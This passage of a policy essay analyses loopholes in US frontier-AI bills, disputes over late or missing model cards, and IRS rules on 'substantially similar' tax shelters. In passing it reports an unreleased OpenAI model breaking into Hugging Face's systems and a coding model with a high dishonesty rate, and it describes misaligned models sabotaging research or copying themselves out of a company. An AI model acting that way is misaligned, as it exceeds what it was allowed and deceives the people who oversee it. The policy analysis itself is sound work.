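But a company is a large developer only if it meets both parts of the test. A laboratory that spends $3 billion over three years and earns $30 million does not qualify, so it needs no safety framework, audit or registration. SB 53 has the same weakness, although its revenue floor is much higher.

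Registration is the bill's closest equivalent to advance notice. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but does not have to mention any particular model or run. The government publishes a list of the companies that have filed. The penalty for not having a current statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, about 1 percent of the minimum average annual spending that qualifies a company as large.

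The bill defines incidents more broadly than California's law does. Theft of a frontier model's parameters, or loss of control over the model, is reportable even if nobody is hurt.

### Is a direct subsidiary an affiliate?

The size tests include the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, so the definition of "affiliate" can affect whether a developer meets them. SB 53 covers companies under direct or indirect control. The FRONTIER Act omits the word "directly" and defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another entity "through an intermediary".

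Suppose an advertising company earns $20 billion a year and directly owns a laboratory that has no revenue and spends $4 billion on AI over three years. Under a literal reading, the two are not affiliates because no other company stands between them, so the laboratory is not a large developer. If the parent owned the laboratory through a holding company, the two would be affiliates and the laboratory would be a large developer. It is hard to imagine that anyone intended this result.

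The text therefore leaves a gap, though a narrower one than it first appears. Large corporate groups often have several layers, so many parents and laboratories would be affiliates anyway. Two sister companies might also be covered if a court treats their shared parent as the intermediary. A parent's payments to its laboratory for models might also count as the laboratory's revenue. A court could decide that Congress obviously meant to include direct subsidiaries, although judges may hesitate to add words to a law that imposes fines of up to $1 million a day. Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's phrase "directly or indirectly".

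### A modification defined by deployment

The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model's parameters and adding a feature, none of which necessarily involves training.

But the same term also appears in the rule for counting computation, which covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" of an earlier foundation model. A change in deployment may use no training compute. The definition also applies only to frontier models, whereas the count must apply to a model that is still below the 10^26 threshold and may be about to cross it.

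The damage to the count is probably small, because the bill names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. But a developer that makes some other change, such as enlarging a trained model and resuming pre-training or merging two models, could argue that it has done neither and has not changed how anything is deployed. A more aggressive developer could argue that the word "other" makes fine-tuning just one kind of substantial modification, so it counts only when it changes deployment. SB 53 avoids both arguments by leaving "material modifications" undefined.

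The definition may matter more for reports. A developer must publish one when it deploys a frontier model that is "new or includes a substantial modification". A developer that heavily retrained a model and swapped the result into the same service, with the same name and features, could call it an update rather than a new model and argue that the deployment had not changed. This relabelling might work even if the model had become much more capable. The government's best answer would be that a model with different parameters and abilities is new whatever its name, but the bill does not define "new" either.

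The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. Those criteria must stay "within the meaning" of the statutory definition. After the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, an Under Secretary who used them to cover retraining in general would risk losing in court. The duty to publish release reports has no delayed start, so developers would have to identify substantial modifications without any criteria for up to six months.

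### Limits that can only rise

The Under Secretary may raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. Under the bill, the official must choose levels that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. The thresholds must be reviewed at least every two years to decide whether "an increase is warranted".

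These instructions conflict. Better algorithms are the usual reason to lower a compute threshold. If the Under Secretary found that models below the threshold had become dangerous, they could publish the finding, but only Congress could lower the threshold.

Small developers mainly fear that an agency will gradually extend a rule written for a handful of companies. Allowing the threshold only to rise removes that fear, which is an argument for the restriction. But the restriction is less necessary because the size tiers would keep the heaviest duties away from small companies even if the compute threshold fell.

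The bill also bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Its definition of a developer has no minimum size, so the ban also applies below the threshold. Trahan's summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, another sponsor, Scott Peters, calls for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would not need a federal release report, and a state probably could not require one.

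### Shutdown orders reach further than reports

Section 8 does cover rebuilt models. It lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, a suspension order also covers any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. It also covers later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's outputs, parameters or internal workings, including most distilled models. The order binds affiliates, successors and anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer.

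None of this language appears in the definition of a reportable model. A developer under an order cannot avoid it by distilling the banned model into a smaller one, but if there were no order, the developer could distil the same model without filing a release report on the result. The difference may be deliberate, because an order names a particular model, so the phrase "in substantial part" creates doubt only for people working with that model. If a general reporting rule used the phrase, every company that trains on AI-written text would have to decide whether it applied to each source.

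Section 8 also contains a similarity test that limits the government. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days, before completing a full finding. But the Secretary may not issue another against "the same or substantially similar" activity unless the facts are materially different. Here the developer benefits from showing that its new project closely resembles the old one, and the government has to identify what has changed.

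### Three other federal proposals

Senator Jerry Moran's bill would cover models designated on the basis of their capabilities. This handles the GPT-5 problem directly, because an efficient model can be designated as easily as a wasteful one, and renaming a model doesn't change its capabilities. But designation causes delay, as it does under the European Commission's power to designate, and the government cannot learn of a planned run from a capability test.

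Anthropic, an AI developer, has circulated a draft bill based on a framework it published in June 2026. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework covers only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A developer of such models with no revenue would therefore be covered if its research budget were large enough. The research budget threshold is three times the spending threshold for the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which works out to about $333 million a year. Anthropic would be writing rules for itself and its competitors, and its draft lets the government block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington.

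Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to know how much AI research is being done by AI. Under its framework, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), covered developers would file confidential disclosures on this every quarter and whenever something material changed, and the government would publish an annual summary. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the idea reached Washington while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

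A disclosure about research would not depend on where one training run ends and the next begins. A developer would report that AI now designs most of its experiments, whatever it calls them. But "material change" and the degree of automation would need definitions. One company might measure automation by lines of code and another by the hours its staff had saved.

| Proposal | What brings a developer in | Status in late November 2026 |
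|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A model above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Introduced in the House; not law |
| Moran bill | Designation by capability | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, plus AI revenue or research spending | Early private draft |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Being a covered developer; reports concern AI's role in research | Advocacy proposal |

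Tam confirms that none of the congressional proposals for mandatory rules had become law by then. Bills from this Congress lapse in January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them after that. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November elections. He doubts that Congress could override a presidential veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, but sees some signs that mandatory incident reporting might attract enough support to do so.

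### Regulating companies instead of models

In its May 2026 *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models*, Americans for Responsible Innovation advised the White House to choose which developers to review rather than which models. The group argued that a modern system's abilities come from a combination of a base model, computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A regulator that measures only one of these will misjudge the system.

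The risk of evasion is an even stronger reason to base coverage on a company's spending. A developer can easily rename a model, but it cannot easily hide billions of dollars in spending from its accountants and investors. Once a law covers the company, it cannot avoid reporting by splitting a run into stages or using a more efficient training method. The exact amount of compute used to train GPT-5 would matter much less if OpenAI had to report on all its most capable models.

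One reply is that money is also an imperfect proxy. A small company that distils a powerful model could stay below every financial threshold in these bills. Company size is a good way to find the organisations that advance the technology, but not those that copy it cheaply.

Regulating companies also leaves open which computations they must report, and a large developer runs thousands a year. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the same 10^26 threshold as before, first to decide whether a company is a frontier developer and then to decide which of its models need reports. The size tests only narrow the group that the compute threshold selects, or add duties within it. A developer that has never crossed 10^26 is outside both laws even if it spends $20 billion a year.

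A law could instead cover any company above a spending threshold and require it to report, say, its five largest training projects each year. The ranking would adjust automatically as algorithms improved. Companies would still argue about whether two stages were one project, but they would gain less from winning, since splitting a very large project might put both halves on the list.

### The worked example under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

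T is again 10^26 operations. Neither text requires notice of the run, so the table shows whether the finished model would need a public report when the developer releases it.

| Version | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: renamed stage | Yes: the total is 1.1T | Yes: the total is 1.1T |
| B: another company does the stage | Unclear: the model passes T, but perhaps neither company does | Probably yes, from the second company |
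| C: distilled from an older model | No: 0.2T | No: 0.2T, though an order against the older model could cover it |

In Version A, both laws count reinforcement learning by the same developer, so the new name has no effect.

In Version B, the finished model took 1.1T of computation, so it is a frontier model under SB 53. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" the amount of computation that defines a frontier model, and the first company used only 0.8T and the second 0.3T. Read literally, the law would leave a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would owe a report. The affiliate rule adds up revenue, not computation, so even two subsidiaries of the same parent could try this argument. If the second company was working under contract, California could reply that the first company used all 1.1T and paid someone else to run part of it.

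The FRONTIER Act omits the words about what the person has used. It covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the limit, and it counts the original run toward that limit. The second company would probably be a frontier developer, but the hospital that fine-tunes a model of 2 × 10^26 operations with a few hundred examples might be one too. It would then have to publish a report before offering the result to others, and report incidents within 72 hours. The hospital could argue that it never used 10^26 operations itself, which is the same argument that creates the gap in California. A minimum share for the later stage, like the European Commission's one third, would separate the company from the hospital.

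In Version C, both laws count only the new model's 0.2T, because distillation into fresh parameters does not modify the older model. The developer is still a frontier developer because of the older model's 2T. If the developer is large enough, its quarterly summaries must still cover the risks of using the older model internally, which could include using it as a teacher.

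## Models released as "experimental" or "not frontier"

Before any of these laws took effect, AI developers had promised governments and the public that they would publish safety information about new models. They usually do this in a model card or system card, which describes how the company tested the model and what risks it found. Each company decided which of its models needed a card. The disputes that followed are the closest thing to evidence of what happens when a developer's own description of a model determines what it must disclose.

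### Google's experimental release

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the large American developers made safety commitments to governments. According to an open letter on the website of the campaign group PauseAI (2025), Google committed to test models "before deploying" them, give "public transparency" about the tests, and disclose whether outsiders such as governments took part.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, called it "experimental" and published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that experimental releases let the company put a model out in a limited way and improve it using feedback, and that the card would follow at the full launch. But Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of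 millions of free users.

The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, alongside a "preview" version that was essentially the same model, according to a timeline from PauseAI. The card was six pages long and did not mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April but didn't name them. It later said it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

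In August, 60 British legislators signed the open letter, which called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Fortune, 2025). They argued that a company could not escape its safety obligations by calling a publicly available model experimental.

Google published the model card late and gave the label as the reason. It is less clear whether Google broke its promise. Google says it tested the model before deploying it, and the commitments, as the letter quotes them, set no deadline for publishing the results. The legislators had a stronger case about outside testers, since Google had promised to disclose their role and the first card left it out. None of this shows that Google chose the label to delay the card. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks late.

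### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. OpenAI's label removed a disclosure rather than postponing it, as Google's had.

The description is open to question. Willison (2025) reports in *GPT-4.1*, a post on his technology blog, that the new models scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4o and the two-month-old GPT-4.5. But a model can write better code than its predecessors without being more dangerous. OpenAI also had reasoning models, such as o1, so the spokesperson may have meant only that GPT-4.1 was not the company's most capable model.

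OpenAI first released GPT-4.1 only to software developers, through its programming interface. It had planned to keep it that way, but VentureBeat reports that it added the model to ChatGPT after users asked for it. This gave the model a much wider audience than OpenAI had in mind when it decided that the model needed no card. A label that is accurate at launch can become outdated in this way.

A company that releases a model every few weeks will not want to write a long report each time, which is an ordinary reason to want some exemption. The day after the GPT-4.1 launch, OpenAI said in a new version of its safety framework that it could now develop and release better models more often. Frequent releases also make an exemption riskier, because several small improvements can add up to a large one without any single model seeming to need a report.

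A developer in California can no longer decide its legal duty by using the phrase loosely, because SB 53 now defines it.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 with a long system card, and the dispute this time was about safeguards. By then SB 53 required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so whether a company had broken the law could depend on how it read its framework.

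OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability in cybersecurity needs, among other things, safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI launched it without the misalignment safeguards and therefore violated SB 53.

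OpenAI had already answered this point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it called its framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do this to the necessary degree. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) said OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

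The text gives both sides some support. The table contains the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", but only in the column that describes the risk, not in the column that lists the safeguards. Another table suggests that OpenAI might require a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability in any area. This slightly supports OpenAI's reading, because for cybersecurity the report would partly duplicate safeguards that the critics say were already compulsory. Still, the critics' reading seems more natural, because anyone looking up the safeguards for a High cybersecurity model would find them listed without a condition.

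OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of its argument. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because it could not rule that level out. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, but treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards.

The limited evidence was mixed. The model failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, an outside company's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, but US government testers saw it continue to make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only after the fact, would not meet the standard for a formal report on safeguards. If the critics are right about what the framework required, much of the evidence for their case is in the card itself.

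A court might find the ambiguity hard to resolve. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in the defendant's favour. A company's framework under SB 53 partly resembles both, because the company writes it and the state can impose penalties for breaking it. The California Attorney General's office declined to tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

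In May 2026 OpenAI adopted a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* continues as company policy. The new document covers models that meet the legal definitions in California and the EU. Under it, OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has reached a given risk level. The document also calls its risk levels for loss of control "exploratory", except those on AI self-improvement. Because it has so few firm triggers, a watchdog would find it harder to show that OpenAI had broken it.

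### When an updated model counts as new

Developers don't repeat months of safety tests after every small update, so their frameworks need a criterion for when a model has changed enough to reassess. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This criterion is general, much like the similarity tests in legislation, but the developer decides whether its own model meets it.

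On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The upgraded version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the group asked Google about new evaluations. Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied. It later said it had also run further tests. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

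Gallagher infers that the public had been using an unannounced new model for seven days. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, partly supports this inference by describing the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That doesn't prove the two had the same parameters, and some of the improvement could have come from more computation on each answer. But Google's test is about performance, and the score had more than doubled, so under that wording it hardly matters whether Google had built a new model or added a new mode to an existing one.

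Even a numerical limit gives little protection if the company can decide afterwards which models it applies to. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model with a dishonesty rate above 50 percent on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9 percent, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compared models by effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of operations. The October 2024 version called for a new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A more efficient model could therefore trigger an assessment even if its training used fewer operations. Small increases also added up,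 so two 2.5-fold increases would pass the threshold because together they make a 6.25-fold increase. The approach is weak because effective compute has to be estimated from test results, and Anthropic made the estimate itself.

A company applying such a test is also under pressure to reach a favorable answer when a lot depends on it. Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the central commitment to pause development if Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account is unusual because it comes from inside a company and describes an incentive that outsiders normally have to guess at.

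Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in a document that the law does not enforce, as OpenAI did a few months later.

### Reports that never appeared

Developers sometimes fail to publish a required document and don't use a label such as "experimental" to justify it. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found no such summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI by March 2026. Some small open-source teams had published one, and four of the five published summaries they assessed were good enough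 to pass.

Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the large companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the duty. If so, the companies had no need to argue that their models were exempt. They might have been able to claim that their latest releases were only updates of models already on sale when the duty began, which have until August 2027 to comply. The researchers do not report that any company has claimed this. A broader definition would not have produced the missing summaries, because the problem was the lack of any penalty.

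### Would a test of access have settled these disputes?

A law could require a report as soon as people outside the company can use a model, whatever the company calls the release. Under such a rule, Google's model card would have been due on 25 March 2025. The law would need an exemption for outside safety testers, who have to use a model before anyone can report their results, and the exemption would have to cover only testers named in advance. Otherwise a company could call all its users testers, and Google came fairly close to that when it talked about collecting feedback from users.

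GPT-4.1 would have needed a card too, because paying customers could use it from the first day. The drawback of such a simple rule is more paperwork. OpenAI released three models that day, and the smallest probably did not need a full report. A short notice comparing each model with one already assessed might be enough, with an update when the company makes the model available to a much larger audience.

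A test of access would not have helped much with GPT-5.3-Codex. Everyone agreed that OpenAI had released the model and was using it internally. The dispute was over whether the model also had to have a particular capability before the safeguards applied. The law could prevent that dispute only by requiring the safeguards for every High cybersecurity model in large-scale use, which the critics believe the framework already did.

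Public access is also the wrong trigger for models that never leave the company. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but here too the company itself had to decide whether the model had reached it.

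OpenAI has since moved towards a test based on use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before it is released to outsiders. A model called experimental would need the same reviews as any other, though OpenAI still carries them out itself. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, before the model would have reached either review, so a reporting duty that starts at deployment, even internal deployment, would have come too late.

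## Tax shelters: a list of reportable schemes with a similarity clause

Promoters of tax shelters, arrangements whose main attraction is a lower tax bill, have long sold old schemes in slightly new forms. Users claim the benefit on an ordinary tax return, where it can look like any other deduction, so the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) often discovered shelters only through audits. The IRS now publishes a list of suspect schemes and requires anyone who uses one, or something "substantially similar", to report it. SB 1047's performance clause would have worked in much the same way, but California never enacted the bill. The IRS has used its similarity clause for more than twenty years, and courts have ruled on it.

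### What Americans have to disclose

The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirement of statement disclosing participation in certain transactions by taxpayers* (2013). Anyone who participates in a "reportable transaction" must describe it on a special form, attach the form to each year's tax return and send the first copy to an IRS office that studies shelters. The form must explain the expected tax benefits and identify everyone involved, and an offer to supply the details on request isn't enough. Reporting a transaction doesn't affect whether its tax treatment is lawful.

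| Category | What makes a transaction reportable |
|---|---|
| Listed transaction | It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a scheme the IRS has identified as tax avoidance |
| Transaction of interest | It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a scheme the IRS suspects |
| Confidential transaction | An adviser restricts what the client may reveal, for a fee of at least $250,000 from a corporation or $50,000 from most others |
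| Contractual protection | The client gets fees back if the tax benefit fails, or pays only if it succeeds |
| Loss transaction | A corporation claims a loss of at least $10 million in one year or $20 million over several; for most individuals the figures are $2 million and $4 million |

The IRS added transactions of interest in 2007, for schemes it thought might be abusive but did not know enough about to list. The last three categories rely on features that often accompany a shelter, rather than on any particular scheme. One such feature is a refund if the tax authority objects, which an ordinary business deal rarely offers. The American system therefore combines a list, a similarity test, general features and numerical limits.

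The regulation also makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a transaction. It treats all steps carried out as part of a plan as one transaction, and it adds up the losses from a transaction over six years. A corporation that claims $9 million in losses a year stays below the one-year limit, but it passes the $20 million multi-year limit in the third year and has to file. Gains elsewhere in the transaction don't reduce the total, so a partnership with a $12 million loss and a $3 million gain is treated as having a $12 million loss.

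### What "substantially similar" means

The regulation's test can be written as

similar expected tax result AND (similar facts OR similar strategy).

A taxpayer who changes every fact can still be covered if the strategy and the expected result stay the same. The reader must interpret the similarity clause "broadly" and in favour of disclosure. Using different entities or different sections of the tax code is not enough to avoid reporting. A favourable opinion from a tax adviser is irrelevant to the comparison.

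One of the regulation's examples is a scheme that uses options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose an investor buys one option for $10 million, sells a nearly opposite one for $9.9 million, and transfers both to a partnership. The investor claims to have put in $10 million, ignoring the obligation created by the option sold. Only $100,000 was at stake, but the inflated figure can produce a large paper loss or hide a real gain. After the IRS listed this scheme, an investor could get the same result with futures or short sales. Under the regulation, these versions are substantially similar to the listed scheme because they also inflate the investor's contribution by ignoring an obligation.

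The duty to report also extends to later owners of the tax benefit. In another example, a company separates the rent from a piece of leased property, so that one party reports the income and another claims the deductions. The company then passes shares carrying an artificial loss to a third party. That party has to file if it knows, or has reason to know, that its loss came indirectly from the listed scheme, but a bank that only lent money to the others does not have to file.

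Some tax advisers objected that people who honestly relied on advice might be penalised for failing to report. The Treasury replied in the Federal Register (2003) that good faith requires taxpayers to be forthcoming and to read the disclosure rules broadly. It accepted that someone might still fail to report in good faith.

Congress created a separate penalty for non-disclosure in 2004. Under section 6707A of the tax code, as amended since, the penalty is 75 percent of the tax saved, subject to a minimum and a maximum. For a listed transaction, the minimum is $10,000 for a company and $5,000 for an individual, and the maximum is $200,000 for a company and $100,000 for an individual. The maximum is lower for other reportable transactions. The taxpayer can owe the penalty even if the tax treatment is lawful.

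### Interior Glass and the replacement plan

*Interior Glass Systems, Inc. v. United States Of America* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how a company whose only shareholder and employee was Michael Yates came to be penalised. In 2005 insurance brokers began selling a plan that supposedly let a company deduct life insurance premiums without the employee declaring any income. Interior Glass joined in 2006 through a broker named Lawrence Cronin. In October 2007 the IRS listed schemes of this kind in Notice 2007-83.

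These schemes use cash-value life insurance, in which part of the premium goes into an investment account that the policyholder controls. Suppose a company pays a premium of $100,000 when ordinary life cover would cost $5,000. The company deducts the full $100,000, and the owner declares only the $5,000 as income. The other $95,000 of the company's profit goes into the owner's investments untaxed.

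The IRS's notice gave four elements of the listed scheme: it used a trust or welfare benefit fund, no collective bargaining agreement governed the contributions, the fund paid premiums on cash-value policies, and the employer deducted more than a certain amount. According to another order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Interior Glass took part in Cronin's original plan in 2008 and in a second plan, also sold by Cronin, from 2009 to 2011. The second plan used a tax-exempt business league instead of a trust. The IRS imposed a $10,000 penalty for each of the four years.

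Interior Glass paid, sued for a refund and argued that the second plan was not a listed transaction. On appeal, Judge Watford, writing for a three-judge panel, ruled against the company in *Interior Glass Systems, Inc. v. United States of America* (2019). Everyone agreed that the plan met three of the four elements.

| Feature | Listed scheme | Second plan | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
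| Intermediary | Trust or welfare benefit fund | Tax-exempt business league | None, because it did the same job |
| Legal basis claimed | Rules on welfare benefits | Rules on group life insurance | None |
| What the money bought | Cash-value policy benefiting the owner | The same | No difference |
| Expected tax result | Company deducts; owner declares little | The same | No difference |

The court considered the essential features to be a small business, a cash-value policy benefiting its owner, an intermediary that paid the premiums, and a deduction without matching income. The similarity test is effective because the IRS defined the scheme partly by the last feature, which was the benefit its users wanted. Cronin's clients could redesign the rest of the plan, but they could not give up that benefit without losing their reason to join. If Yates had declared the whole premium as income,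 the plan would no longer have resembled the listed one, but it would not have saved him much tax either.

Interior Glass also argued that a definition covering its plan would be unconstitutionally vague. Watford applied the standard for civil penalties, which is whether "a person of ordinary intelligence" could tell what was covered. He called the case easy because the definition rejected both differences the company relied on. The ruling is therefore less useful as a guide to hard cases, since a promoter with a truly different strategy and a similar result would have had a better argument.

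The company had to pay the penalty before a judge could consider any of this. The court found the arrangement fair because the IRS's appeals office could review the penalty first, and because deciding whether schemes are similar mostly means comparing two sets of documents. A wrongly penalised taxpayer still has to pay and then wait for a refund.

Promoters often seem to claim that their plans are different from the ones already listed. *Transaction Substantially Similar to Listed Transaction, Taxpayer Subject to Penalties*, a note for tax professionals from Current Federal Tax Developments, says that most advisers have heard this claim. The IRS's similarity clause makes it much less useful, but only once the IRS has listed a scheme to compare the plan with.

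### Why courts set aside some listings

Three years later another appeals court refused to enforce the same notice. Mann Construction, a Michigan company, had set up a trust in 2013 that paid for cash-value life insurance benefiting its two owners. Nobody reported it, and in 2019 the IRS fined the company $10,000 and the owners $8,642 and $7,794. Mann had kept the type of trust that Interior Glass replaced with its second plan, so its case looked weaker on the facts.

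The challenger won on procedural grounds. In the opinion reproduced in Tax Notes' *Sixth Circuit Holds IRS Didn’t Comply With APA in Issuing Notice* (2022), Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton distinguished two kinds of agency rule. An interpretive rule explains what a statute already requires, and an agency can publish it without consultation. A legislative rule creates a new duty, and before issuing one the agency must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them. The IRS notice created a new duty to report these insurance plans, and anyone who failed to do so risked fines and even prosecution. It was therefore a legislative rule, and the IRS had issued it without inviting comments.

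The IRS replied that Congress had known about its practice of listing schemes by notice and had accepted it. Sutton answered that Congress must make an exemption from public consultation clear, and that its silence was not enough. Mann Construction won on this point, so the court did not rule on its other argument, that its trust fell outside the notice, and did not apply the definition of "substantially similar". Interior Glass had not challenged the validity of that definition. The two appeals courts therefore did not disagree about what the term means.

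The United States Tax Court reached a similar conclusion in November 2022 about a far more expensive scheme, the syndicated conservation easement. It set aside the IRS notice that listed these schemes because the IRS had skipped public consultation. The notice was issued in December 2016 and covered transactions back to January 2010. In these schemes, investors buy into a partnership that owns land. The partnership gives up the right to develop the land, values that right very generously and passes the charitable deduction to the investors. *Green Valley v. CIR* (2022) concerned four such partnerships and reports deductions of about $22.5 million to $22.6 million each for three of them.

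The law firm Caplin & Drysdale's note *Obtaining Refunds of Section 6707A and Section 6707 Penalties* pointed out that Mann Construction's victory put 36 notices of listed transactions and 6 notices of transactions of interest in doubt. Another firm, Greenberg Traurig, wrote that the IRS had penalised thousands of taxpayers for not disclosing listed transactions. Both firms wanted clients seeking refunds, but the legal problem was real, because the IRS had issued most of its listings in the same way as the notice that Mann Construction had challenged.

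The IRS disagreed with both decisions and said it would keep defending its notices in other parts of the country. It also began relisting schemes by regulation, after public comment. It proposed a regulation on conservation easements in December 2022 and finalized it almost two years later, in October 2024, whereas the earlier listing had taken effect on the day it was published.

The disclosure rule reduces the harm from this delay by also covering transactions that the IRS lists after the taxpayer has filed a return. The taxpayer normally has 90 days from the listing to report the transaction, as long as the IRS can still assess tax for a year in which the taxpayer took part. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a taxpayer must disclose a January 2008 transaction that the IRS lists in May 2011. A promoter can therefore sell a new scheme for a while, but the buyers may have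 to report it later.

Most of the AI laws described earlier have no comparable rule. Suppose a regulator decided in 2028 that a certain kind of distillation produced dangerous models. With a rule like the IRS's, it could require reports on earlier projects of that kind without penalising developers for not having reported them before. The regulator would also have to require developers to keep the relevant records, as the tax regulation does.

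### Reporting to be safe

A taxpayer who is unsure whether a transaction is covered can file a "protective" disclosure. It must contain the same information as any other disclosure, and the IRS treats it the same way. Asking the IRS for a ruling does not suspend the duty to report.

This makes unnecessary filings a sensible choice for cautious people. If p is the probability that a transaction is covered, P the expected penalty for silence and c the cost of filing, a taxpayer who cares only about these costs will file when

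p × P > c.

Suppose the form costs $2,000 in professional fees. If the penalty for not filing is $10,000, filing is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 20 percent chance that the transaction is covered. With a $200,000 penalty, the threshold falls to 1 percent, so a taxpayer would file even when almost sure that it didn't have to. This assumes that the IRS always discovers a failure to file. A lower chance of discovery would reduce the number of such filings.

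Someone using an abusive shelter has more reason to avoid reporting it, because disclosure may prompt an audit that wipes out the tax savings. If the shelter saves $5 million in tax, a penalty of at most $200,000 for hiding it may seem a reasonable risk, although the user could face other penalties for underpaying. A broad similarity test with a capped penalty may therefore produce many reports from careful taxpayers and few from the abusive shelter users it was meant to catch. Raising the cap would push those users to report, but it would also make careful taxpayers file even more.

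### Hallmarks instead of named schemes

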